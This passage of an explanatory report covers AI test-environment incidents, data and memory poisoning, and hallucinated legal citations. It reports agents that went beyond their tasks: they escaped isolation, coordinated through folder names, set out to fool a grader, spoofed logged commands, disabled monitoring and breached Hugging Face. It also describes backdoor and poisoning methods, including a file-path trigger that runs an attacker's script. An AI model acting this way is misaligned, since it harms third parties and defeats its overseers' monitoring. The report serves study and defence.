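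Opus 4.7 instead identified the company as real but treated it as in scope for the exercise. Adding a record of the company's years in business hardly changed how often the model went on to interact with the company's system (69% without the record, 67% with it). A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, with most of the remaining interactions limited to reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A test therefore has to establish whether the target is real and whether the model may attack it, and the people running the test are in the best position to know both.

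Putting accurate information about the test in the prompt once is not enough. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### Checking that the network is closed

Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that the company admitted a "failure of operational security" and that a misunderstanding led to the misconfiguration. Two teams can each assume the other has closed the connection, so testing whether it is closed is safer.

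The simplest test is to try to reach an outside address before the run starts. Trying this only from the model's own machine might not have been enough, because the research model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task. The test has to cover every machine the model might take over.

A network log can reveal problems that the test missed. In a network that should have no outside traffic, a single successful connection to a public address shows that something is wrong, regardless of what is written in the prompt or the model's output. Detecting such a connection from text is much harder. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, the first stage flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs.

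Complete isolation isn't always possible, because some tests need the internet. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Such a test needs a network that allows connections only to a list of permitted addresses.

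### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident involved far more agents. In July 2026, the company was testing a research model it never meant to release, and its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

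These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed.

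The agents had no direct connection to one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, called Artifactory. They could create folders there and read the names of each other's folders, so they wrote messages as folder names. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store in under a week.

Many agents were looking for help with tasks that had no solution. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the hacking. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any method except the intended one. They had read a paper describing a grader that checked for this, so they set out to fool the grader.

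OpenAI wasn't running that check. According to METR, the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. As in Anthropic's tests, the agents had wrong information about their surroundings, though this time it made them try harder to get around a safeguard that didn't exist. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, which fits better with the fact that they could already calculate the flags.

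On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. They downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face says they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

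### One message, one run and the whole group

The first message on the main board asked for ideas about a bug that led nowhere. A programmer might post the same question at work, and the agent could post it using only the permissions for installing software. The message was unusual because the agent was supposed to be isolated, and a classifier would need to know about that rule to detect a problem.

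Later messages were much easier to judge. An agent that posts stolen credentials and invites others to use them is plainly doing something wrong, so a classifier that reads one message at a time could have caught parts of the attack, as one did with split-up goals in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark.

A single agent's full record would have shown more. Agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the board, and their reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI later ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky commands, on a sample of these runs. The system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. So the case for watching the group doesn't depend on each run looking innocent.

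How much an alert would help depends largely on what the operator does with it. An operator who saw one misbehaving agent might stop it and consider the matter closed, but the agent's discoveries would remain on the board. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget. Stopping the original agent after that would have changed very little, because the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to the newcomer.

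Some behaviour also makes sense only when you look at the agents as a group. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, such as taking down the program they were meant to attack, so that others could learn from the result. Someone who saw only the actions in one run might mistake this for a clumsy failure.

The records of single runs weren't fully reliable either. Agents developed a way to make the record show one command while the system ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 runs. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Agents also discussed the technique openly on the message board, which was a separate record.

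A useful group monitor could simply count how many supposedly isolated agents create folders in a shared store, and how many read folders that other agents created, without needing to understand any messages. Both counts would have risen quickly, since 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board.

Working out what the group is doing takes much more effort. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the incident during six days at OpenAI. Most of the runs were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report worries that an employee responsible for hundreds of agents will have to rely on summaries with the same bias, and may not recognise coordination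 even when the alerts are correct. A monitor that only counts contacts avoids this bias but doesn't show whether the contacts are harmful.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- On about 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using the software store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
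- On 4 July agents overloaded the store and it went down. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July by another route. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security tool raised a new alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main findings that OpenAI hadn't known its agents were carrying out the attack.

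On 27 June, as with the Tumbler Ridge account, people reviewed a warning and chose not to escalate it. But stopping a test does far less harm than a police visit, so the threshold for escalating should have been much lower. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

The fix in early July was also too narrow. It closed the known routes through a service but left that service able to contact the outside world, and the agents found a new flaw in it. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. It now plans two independent layers of network limits, so that an agent that takes over one machine still can't open a path to the internet. Applying least privilege to a whole network in this way will slow some research, since agents often need to install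 software or look things up.

### Traffic that no monitor read

A classifier can only judge the traffic that someone sends to it. If a share c of harmful runs passes through a monitor, and the monitor catches a share r of those, then

overall recall = c × r.

Suppose a company monitors 95% of its traffic and catches 99% of the harmful runs in it. If half of all harmful runs happen in the other 5%, the company catches just under half of the total. Its overall detection rate depends on the share of harmful runs it monitors, and these runs may be concentrated where it has switched its safeguards off.

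In both sets of incidents, some of the most capable models were working on hacking tasks with less supervision than a customer's coding assistant would get. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research. Like Anthropic, and for the same good reason, it had also turned off its hacking classifiers for the tests. Anthropic's incidents happened in a partner's test environment, which was not covered by the monitors that Anthropic later tried on the records.

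OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. Both claims are plausible, especially because these monitors don't have to treat all hacking as suspicious. But the companies built or expanded the monitors after learning what to look for, so the results are weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident.

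OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools. Anthropic requires partners to meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Companies also have to keep agents from switching the monitoring off. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

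### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings in May, June and July give that claim some support, although OpenAI's staff may not have understood them at the time.

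The state also says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about the rest (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the undisclosed incidents were trivial or serious.

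OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from both the company and the foundation linked to it. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

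## Poisoned training data and poisoned memory

The agents in those tests had wrong information about their surroundings, but nobody had planted it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants wrong information in the data a model learns from or in material it looks up later. The harm may appear months afterwards, in a conversation the attacker takes no part in.

### Three places to look for poison

A program could look for poison when a document enters the training data, when the finished model answers someone, or when an assistant retrieves a note it saved earlier. For each point, the table shows the text that a classifier would read if it judged one text at a time.

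| Point | The "message" | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A document enters the training data | One web page, or one example question with its answer | The other documents that teach the same thing |
| The model answers | One prompt and its response | The training data behind the answer |
| An assistant retrieves a stored note | The note, as it re-enters the model's input | Who caused the assistant to save it |

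A training document doesn't cross a message boundary, because nobody is using the model yet. But a filter that scores training documents one by one has the same limits as a per-message classifier, so the paired-case test applies to it too.

### The 250-document experiment

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

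Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The amount of clean text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained 72 models in total, including some variations in the amount of clean text and three runs of each set-up.

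With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack used.

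The result is narrow, however. A chatbot that writes nonsense after an odd phrase is mostly a nuisance, and the researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. After fine-tuning on poisoned examples, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the dataset.

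Inspecting documents one by one would probably detect the gibberish attack, because few useful web pages contain hundreds of random tokens. This filter can be far more aggressive than one that blocks customers or reports them to the police, because throwing out a harmless web page hurts almost nobody.

Misses are the bigger problem. If the filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, and its misses are random, the attacker has to plant about

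n = 250 / (1 − r)

documents to get 250 through. Against a filter that catches 99%, that is 25,000, which is not much work for a program. The attacker can also look for poison that reads more like an ordinary page.

### A backdoor that runs a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs terminal commands.

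The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which Anthropic's staff might type, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything. When a request included such a path, the backdoored agent was supposed to issue a command that downloaded a script from the attacker's address and ran it. The largest model produced this command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

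Some of the documents imitated a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note that, after a software update, a certain folder's set-up step now runs the script. The prose documents were the hardest to spot and also the most effective, producing the 92.7%, compared with only 3.2% for the imitation conversations.

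This attack needed far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues reported. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of requests. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a more useful backdoor would need.

A single prose document would look like normal documentation to a filter, because real software notes often tell people to download and run a script. The same unfamiliar web address appearing in half a million pages with supposedly different authors is suspicious. A program that counted addresses across the whole collection could easily detect this, although 2,500 repetitions would stand out much less.

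A classifier could also detect the attack from the agent's command. But commands of the same form install many legitimate programs, so the classifier would need information about which addresses are safe. Hu and colleagues consider controls on the agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. A sandbox that allows downloads only from approved addresses would stop the script.

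### Traits that no document shows

In the command attack, every poisoned document contained the command. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which the training data contains no visible trace of what the model learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method, a form of distillation. The researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, have it continue lists of numbers, and train a student model on them. The student sometimes acquires the obsession, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

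Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the model both started from before any fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a newer test of that condition. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. Another copy of it, trained on those sequences, named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training, so a weaker preference can transfer without a shared base model.

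Inspecting the lists one by one can't work, because a teacher with no preference for cats could produce any of them. Researchers have also tried data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that filtering with it doesn't reliably remove the effect.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports passing on a backdoor and a tendency to hack in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. These results were sensitive to the exact set-up, and researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

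#### A filter that knew the attack

In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues made a version that works across model families and with ordinary text. They instructed Google's Gemma 3 to favour the United Kingdom and had it answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly. Then they removed every answer in which a keyword search or another model found any sign of the bias. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. But after training on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the UK in about half its answers to questions about its favourites.

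The researchers next used a model as a filter, telling it exactly how the attack worked and which country it promoted, and asked it to find the poisoned examples. It flagged under 6% of them, which is no better than similar filters' false-alarm rates on clean data. After training on the examples it didn't flag, GPT-4.1 still named the UK 56% of the time. Having another model reword every answer reduced this only to 44%.

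The examples did contain a weak signal. The researchers trained a classifier on samples of clean data and of four kinds of poison, and it identified the right category about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Weak evidence adds up over a large batch, as it did with the copiers' accounts, so a test of the whole dataset might show that someone had tampered with it even if no test could identify which examples to remove. The buyer could then reject it all. But this classifier had learned from samples of the actual poison, which a buyer would rarely have.

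One answer from the finished model wouldn't reveal much either, since a model trained on clean data may also name the UK. The researchers measured the preference by asking 50 versions of the question and comparing the results with the clean model's.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to poison chatbots comes from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day, mostly material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) says the network aims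 to influence chatbots more than human readers.

Accounts differ on how the articles reach the chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says they enter the training data. But Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard referring to "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds when it searches the web. The difference matters because an operator can remove a website from search results within a day, while removing what a model has already learned is much harder.

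#### How much it affects answers

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found much less influence than NewsGuard did. In April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation.

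Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to very specific questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers call these gaps in coverage data voids, and think they explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. But both explanations can be true, because someone who invents an event also creates a data void, since no reliable outlet will have reported it.

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claims it repeated as true 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. GDI chose these questions because they were hard, so the 70% rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users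 see such claims.

A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources. At least for this election, the language of the question probably mattered far more than Pravda's mass publishing.

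#### What one article shows

An article reporting that Russian troops have captured a village reads the same whether the report is true or false. GDI gives the example of Volnoye in Ukraine, which it says Russia had not taken. When asked about it eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. A filter would need information about who published the article and whether an independent source had confirmed it. If 150 sites copy one ministry's statement, they should count as one source.

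Blocking known sites gives only limited protection. When GDI removed 191 sites from Claude's search results, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the false claim stayed about the same (10 and 13 of 34), perhaps because other sites had repeated it.

### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

Anyone who can add a note to an assistant's memory can influence its later answers. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that do this to promote themselves. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and also remember the company as a trusted source.

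In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 legitimate businesses, some of them in health and finance. These were attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

The prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. People sometimes ask an assistant to remember a site they trust, so a classifier that reads only the prompt can't determine whether the user intended the request. It could do much better if its input also showed that the text came from a link. Microsoft advises security teams to search emails and chat messages for links that open an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

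Weeks later, only the note remains, and it looks like any other saved preference. The best time to catch a poisoned note is therefore when the assistant saves it, while its source is still known.

#### Logs that leave out what came back

A planted note can also make an agent steal data. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks in which an agent reads a malicious document and saves an instruction from it. In a later session, the agent retrieves the instruction and emails information to the attacker.

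Leong's detector used only the names, number and order of the agent's tool calls in the log of that whole later session, not the contents of the notes or emails. In all 289 successful attacks where the agent could get the instruction only through a logged memory call, it made that call before sending the data. An agent that looks up a client's address and then emails the client leaves the same log, so this sequence alone can't identify an attack.

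In tests with 13 models, 25 to 58% of harmless runs showed the pattern. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the alerts would be correct. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter. Checking for outside recipients didn't solve the problem, because in another test it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outsiders. Requiring both the pattern and an outside recipient still flagged 45% of them.

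Some systems don't log the retrieval, because the software around the model automatically adds relevant notes to the model's input. In one comparison, the pattern appeared in all 39 successful attacks that used a memory call and in none of the 57 that used automatic retrieval. Leong points out that standard logging tools can already record automatic retrievals. But to distinguish the client's address from the attacker's, the log also has to include what was retrieved, and preferably where the note originally came from.

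### Controls on data and memory

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who supplied it and when. It lets a company act on facts that the text doesn't contain. If one document turns out to be poisoned, the company can find everything else from the same source. It can also treat copies of one article as a single report. The record has to stay with the data whenever the data is copied or cleaned, which takes work.

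A known source can still contain poison. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. Training only on carefully checked sources would also leave much less text, so provenance is easier to enforce for fine-tuning data, which companies often buy from a few suppliers. A buyer can ask which model wrote the data and under what instructions, and can limit how much of the dataset any one supplier provides. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, so mixing in clean data weakened it. Adding clean data would do little against an attack like the 250-document one, which depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

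Testing the finished model can find some of what the filters miss. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem in every test, but it also flagged one in 30% of tests on a clean model. The method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess, and could sensibly start with ordinary text that an attacker would expect to find at the target company, such as its name in a file path.

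Microsoft advises users to look through an assistant's saved notes, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory from time to time. Most people will probably forget to do this. An assistant could instead show each new note before saving it, along with the page or link it came from, and delete notes from outside sources after a month unless the user confirms them. Expiry limits how long a planted note can do harm, but the note can still influence a purchase the next day. The assistant would also have to ask for confirmation rarely, or users would approve notes as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands.

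## Invented citations in court filings: reliance on wrong answers

A language model can make something up and present it as fact, even when nobody has planted false information. This is called a hallucination. The harm often depends on what the reader does with it. Overreliance means acting on a model's output without checking it as much as needed, and courts keep unusually good public records of it.

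The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and handed in what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, partly because they kept defending the decisions after they were questioned.

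### How common these cases are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started that database in April 2025. With a few exceptions, it counts only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. By Vaquill AI's figures, about two-thirds of the cases listed in October came from the United States, partly because American court records are easier to get.

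The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the fall mainly to better models. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because he finds some cases late. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and the November article, but he had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases were from earlier quarters.

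Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented case per 41,000 American lawsuits since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, divided the errors that courts noticed by all lawsuits, including those in which nobody used AI. Invented citations are rare in the courts as a whole, but that is weak evidence about the risk to a lawyer who files an unchecked AI draft.

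### Fourteen cases that didn't exist

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer defending the company Affable Avenue in a trademark suit, asked a New York federal court to dismiss the case. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. A lawyer for another defendant noticed and emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive database subscription and couldn't verify some citations, and he asked the other lawyer to check them for him.

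In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla gives an unusually detailed account of how the lawyer, Feldman, worked. Feldman said he put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs and never checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, at a bar association library, but he said he hadn't had time.

When the judge ordered him to explain, his reply included a quotation supposedly from the *Mata* decision. It came from an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. That August, while waiting for a hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief that cited another invented case.

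On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the client lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. She wrote that she objected to Feldman's refusal to verify his filings and his evasive answers afterwards, not to AI itself. The court later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

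### Whether the citation is wrong

Feldman's August brief cited a supposed 2018 appeal decision, Himmelstein v. Comcast, at "908 F.3d 49", meaning page 49 of volume 908 in a series of federal appeal decisions. That page belongs to a criminal case from a different court. But the citation has the right form, so a classifier that checks each message separately could easily fail to flag it.

The text did contain one small clue. Feldman also cited a lower-court decision in the same case, which he dated 2012, but the real decision on the page he gave is from 2014. A classifier trained on enough case law might detect that the volume and year don't match. If the model had invented a matching pair, the text would have contained no clue.

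In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how much search helps AI catch errors in legal briefs. They inserted five kinds of error into 1,300 excerpts from briefs, most of them written before AI tools were common. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than when it couldn't. Without search, it still caught well over half, probably because it had learned a lot of case law in training. It would presumably do worse on recent or obscure cases if it couldn't search for them.

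| Error | What the checker needs | Share caught with search |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | An index of cases | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | An index of cases | 97.1% |
| The quotation isn't in the case | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

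The last figure is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Access to a better database would fix that, but a better model wouldn't.

Invented material in court filings can include testimony as well as case law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A checker would have needed the trial record to catch the false testimony.

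The researchers' summary doesn't include a false-positive rate, but false alarms do little harm in this task. Suppose four of a brief's 60 citations are wrong, and a checker flags all four along with 5% of the correct ones. The lawyer gets about seven flags, more than half of them right, and each false one wastes a few minutes. This is far better than flagging violent users, where nearly every flag was wrong and a mistake could send the police to someone's door.

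What a citation is checked against matters more than how many times it is checked. If three independent rounds of checking had each caught 82.8% of errors, together they would have missed only about one error in 200. Feldman's fourteen errors got past all three rounds, if the rounds happened as he described. He had told the other lawyer that his tools didn't verify Westlaw citations.

### Whether anyone checked it

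Two lawyers could ask a chatbot the same question and get the same answer, which cites an invented case. One might look the case up, find nothing and delete it, while the other files a brief that cites it. Because the two exchanges are identical, no person or program could tell from them which lawyer will mislead a court. A citation checker could warn both lawyers about the case, but it couldn't identify which of them would otherwise have relied on it.

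Reading the whole conversation reveals only by luck whether a lawyer checked the citations. A careful lawyer might come back to complain that a case doesn't exist, but many would just close the window. A request for a final version to file in ten minutes is a weak hint that the user won't check. The law firm is in a better position to tell than the AI company, because its own systems could record whether anyone opened each cited decision before the firm filed the brief. Someone could open a decision without reading it, but the record would still be much better evidence than the chat.

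### Warnings

Because the AI company can't tell the two lawyers apart, the obvious measure is to warn everyone, but lawyers have already had plenty of warnings. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suspected that publicity about *Mata* would keep many of them from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that hope naive. Rodriguez (2026), a law professor, describes an "alarming rise" in fictitious AI output in federal court filings despite the *Mata* sanctions. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has continued despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

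This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems, because lawyers who took a warning seriously never appear in Charlotin's database. AI use was also growing, so the share of users who don't check citations could have fallen while the number of filings with invented ones rose. Feldman's case is stronger evidence of how an individual responds to warnings, since he ignored a specific list of his own errors and then a judge's order, but he was clearly not a typical lawyer.

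The experiment on Claude Code's approval prompts better shows the effect of repetition, since testers rejected far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. They were approving code rather than reading law, and they didn't risk losing a professional licence. Still, people stop noticing warnings like a line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. A warning that appears only beside a citation the checker couldn't find would be much rarer, and it would show the lawyer what to look up.

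### Sign-off and verification duties

A Delaware case shows how sensible rules can fail. In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief that contained invented quotations and made legal claims the cited cases didn't support. The day after the other side pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. In her 1 July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) wrote that a lawyer can't hand the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

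*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking it himself. In November the judge fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policy and training.

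That outcome gives firms a reason to write policies and train people, which is probably good on balance. But it also lets a firm avoid a penalty by having safeguards, even if they didn't work. No one read the cases, even though the signature established who was responsible for the filing.

A stricter rule requires evidence of the check. After an earlier incident, one firm began requiring a copy of the court's decision for every quotation, according to Langham (2026). Nobody can supply a copy of a case that doesn't exist, so this should stop errors like those in *Mata*. It would help less with errors like those in the Delaware brief, where at least some of the cases were real and somebody had to read them to see the problem. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026), a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer in May 2026 to take a course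 on AI and set up "clear procedures" at her firm, though how much that helps depends on what the procedures require.

### Disclosure rules and sanctions

Some courts ask people to say whether they used AI. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*, for example, followed a motion with false citations in 2025. Disclosure may make a judge or an opponent look harder, but like the classifier, it doesn't distinguish careful lawyers from careless ones, because both would truthfully write that they had used AI.

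People also don't always disclose their use of AI. An American medical journal found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, while only 9% of researchers disclosed it when asked, according to Fortune (2026). If the journal's detection was accurate, at least three-quarters of the papers with AI text had no disclosure.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that at least addresses the relevant fact, by requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already promise something close to this whenever they sign a filing, so Clio argues that they need to follow the existing rules rather than get new ones. That is mostly right for lawyers, but a specific rule could help people who represent themselves and have never heard of the general one.

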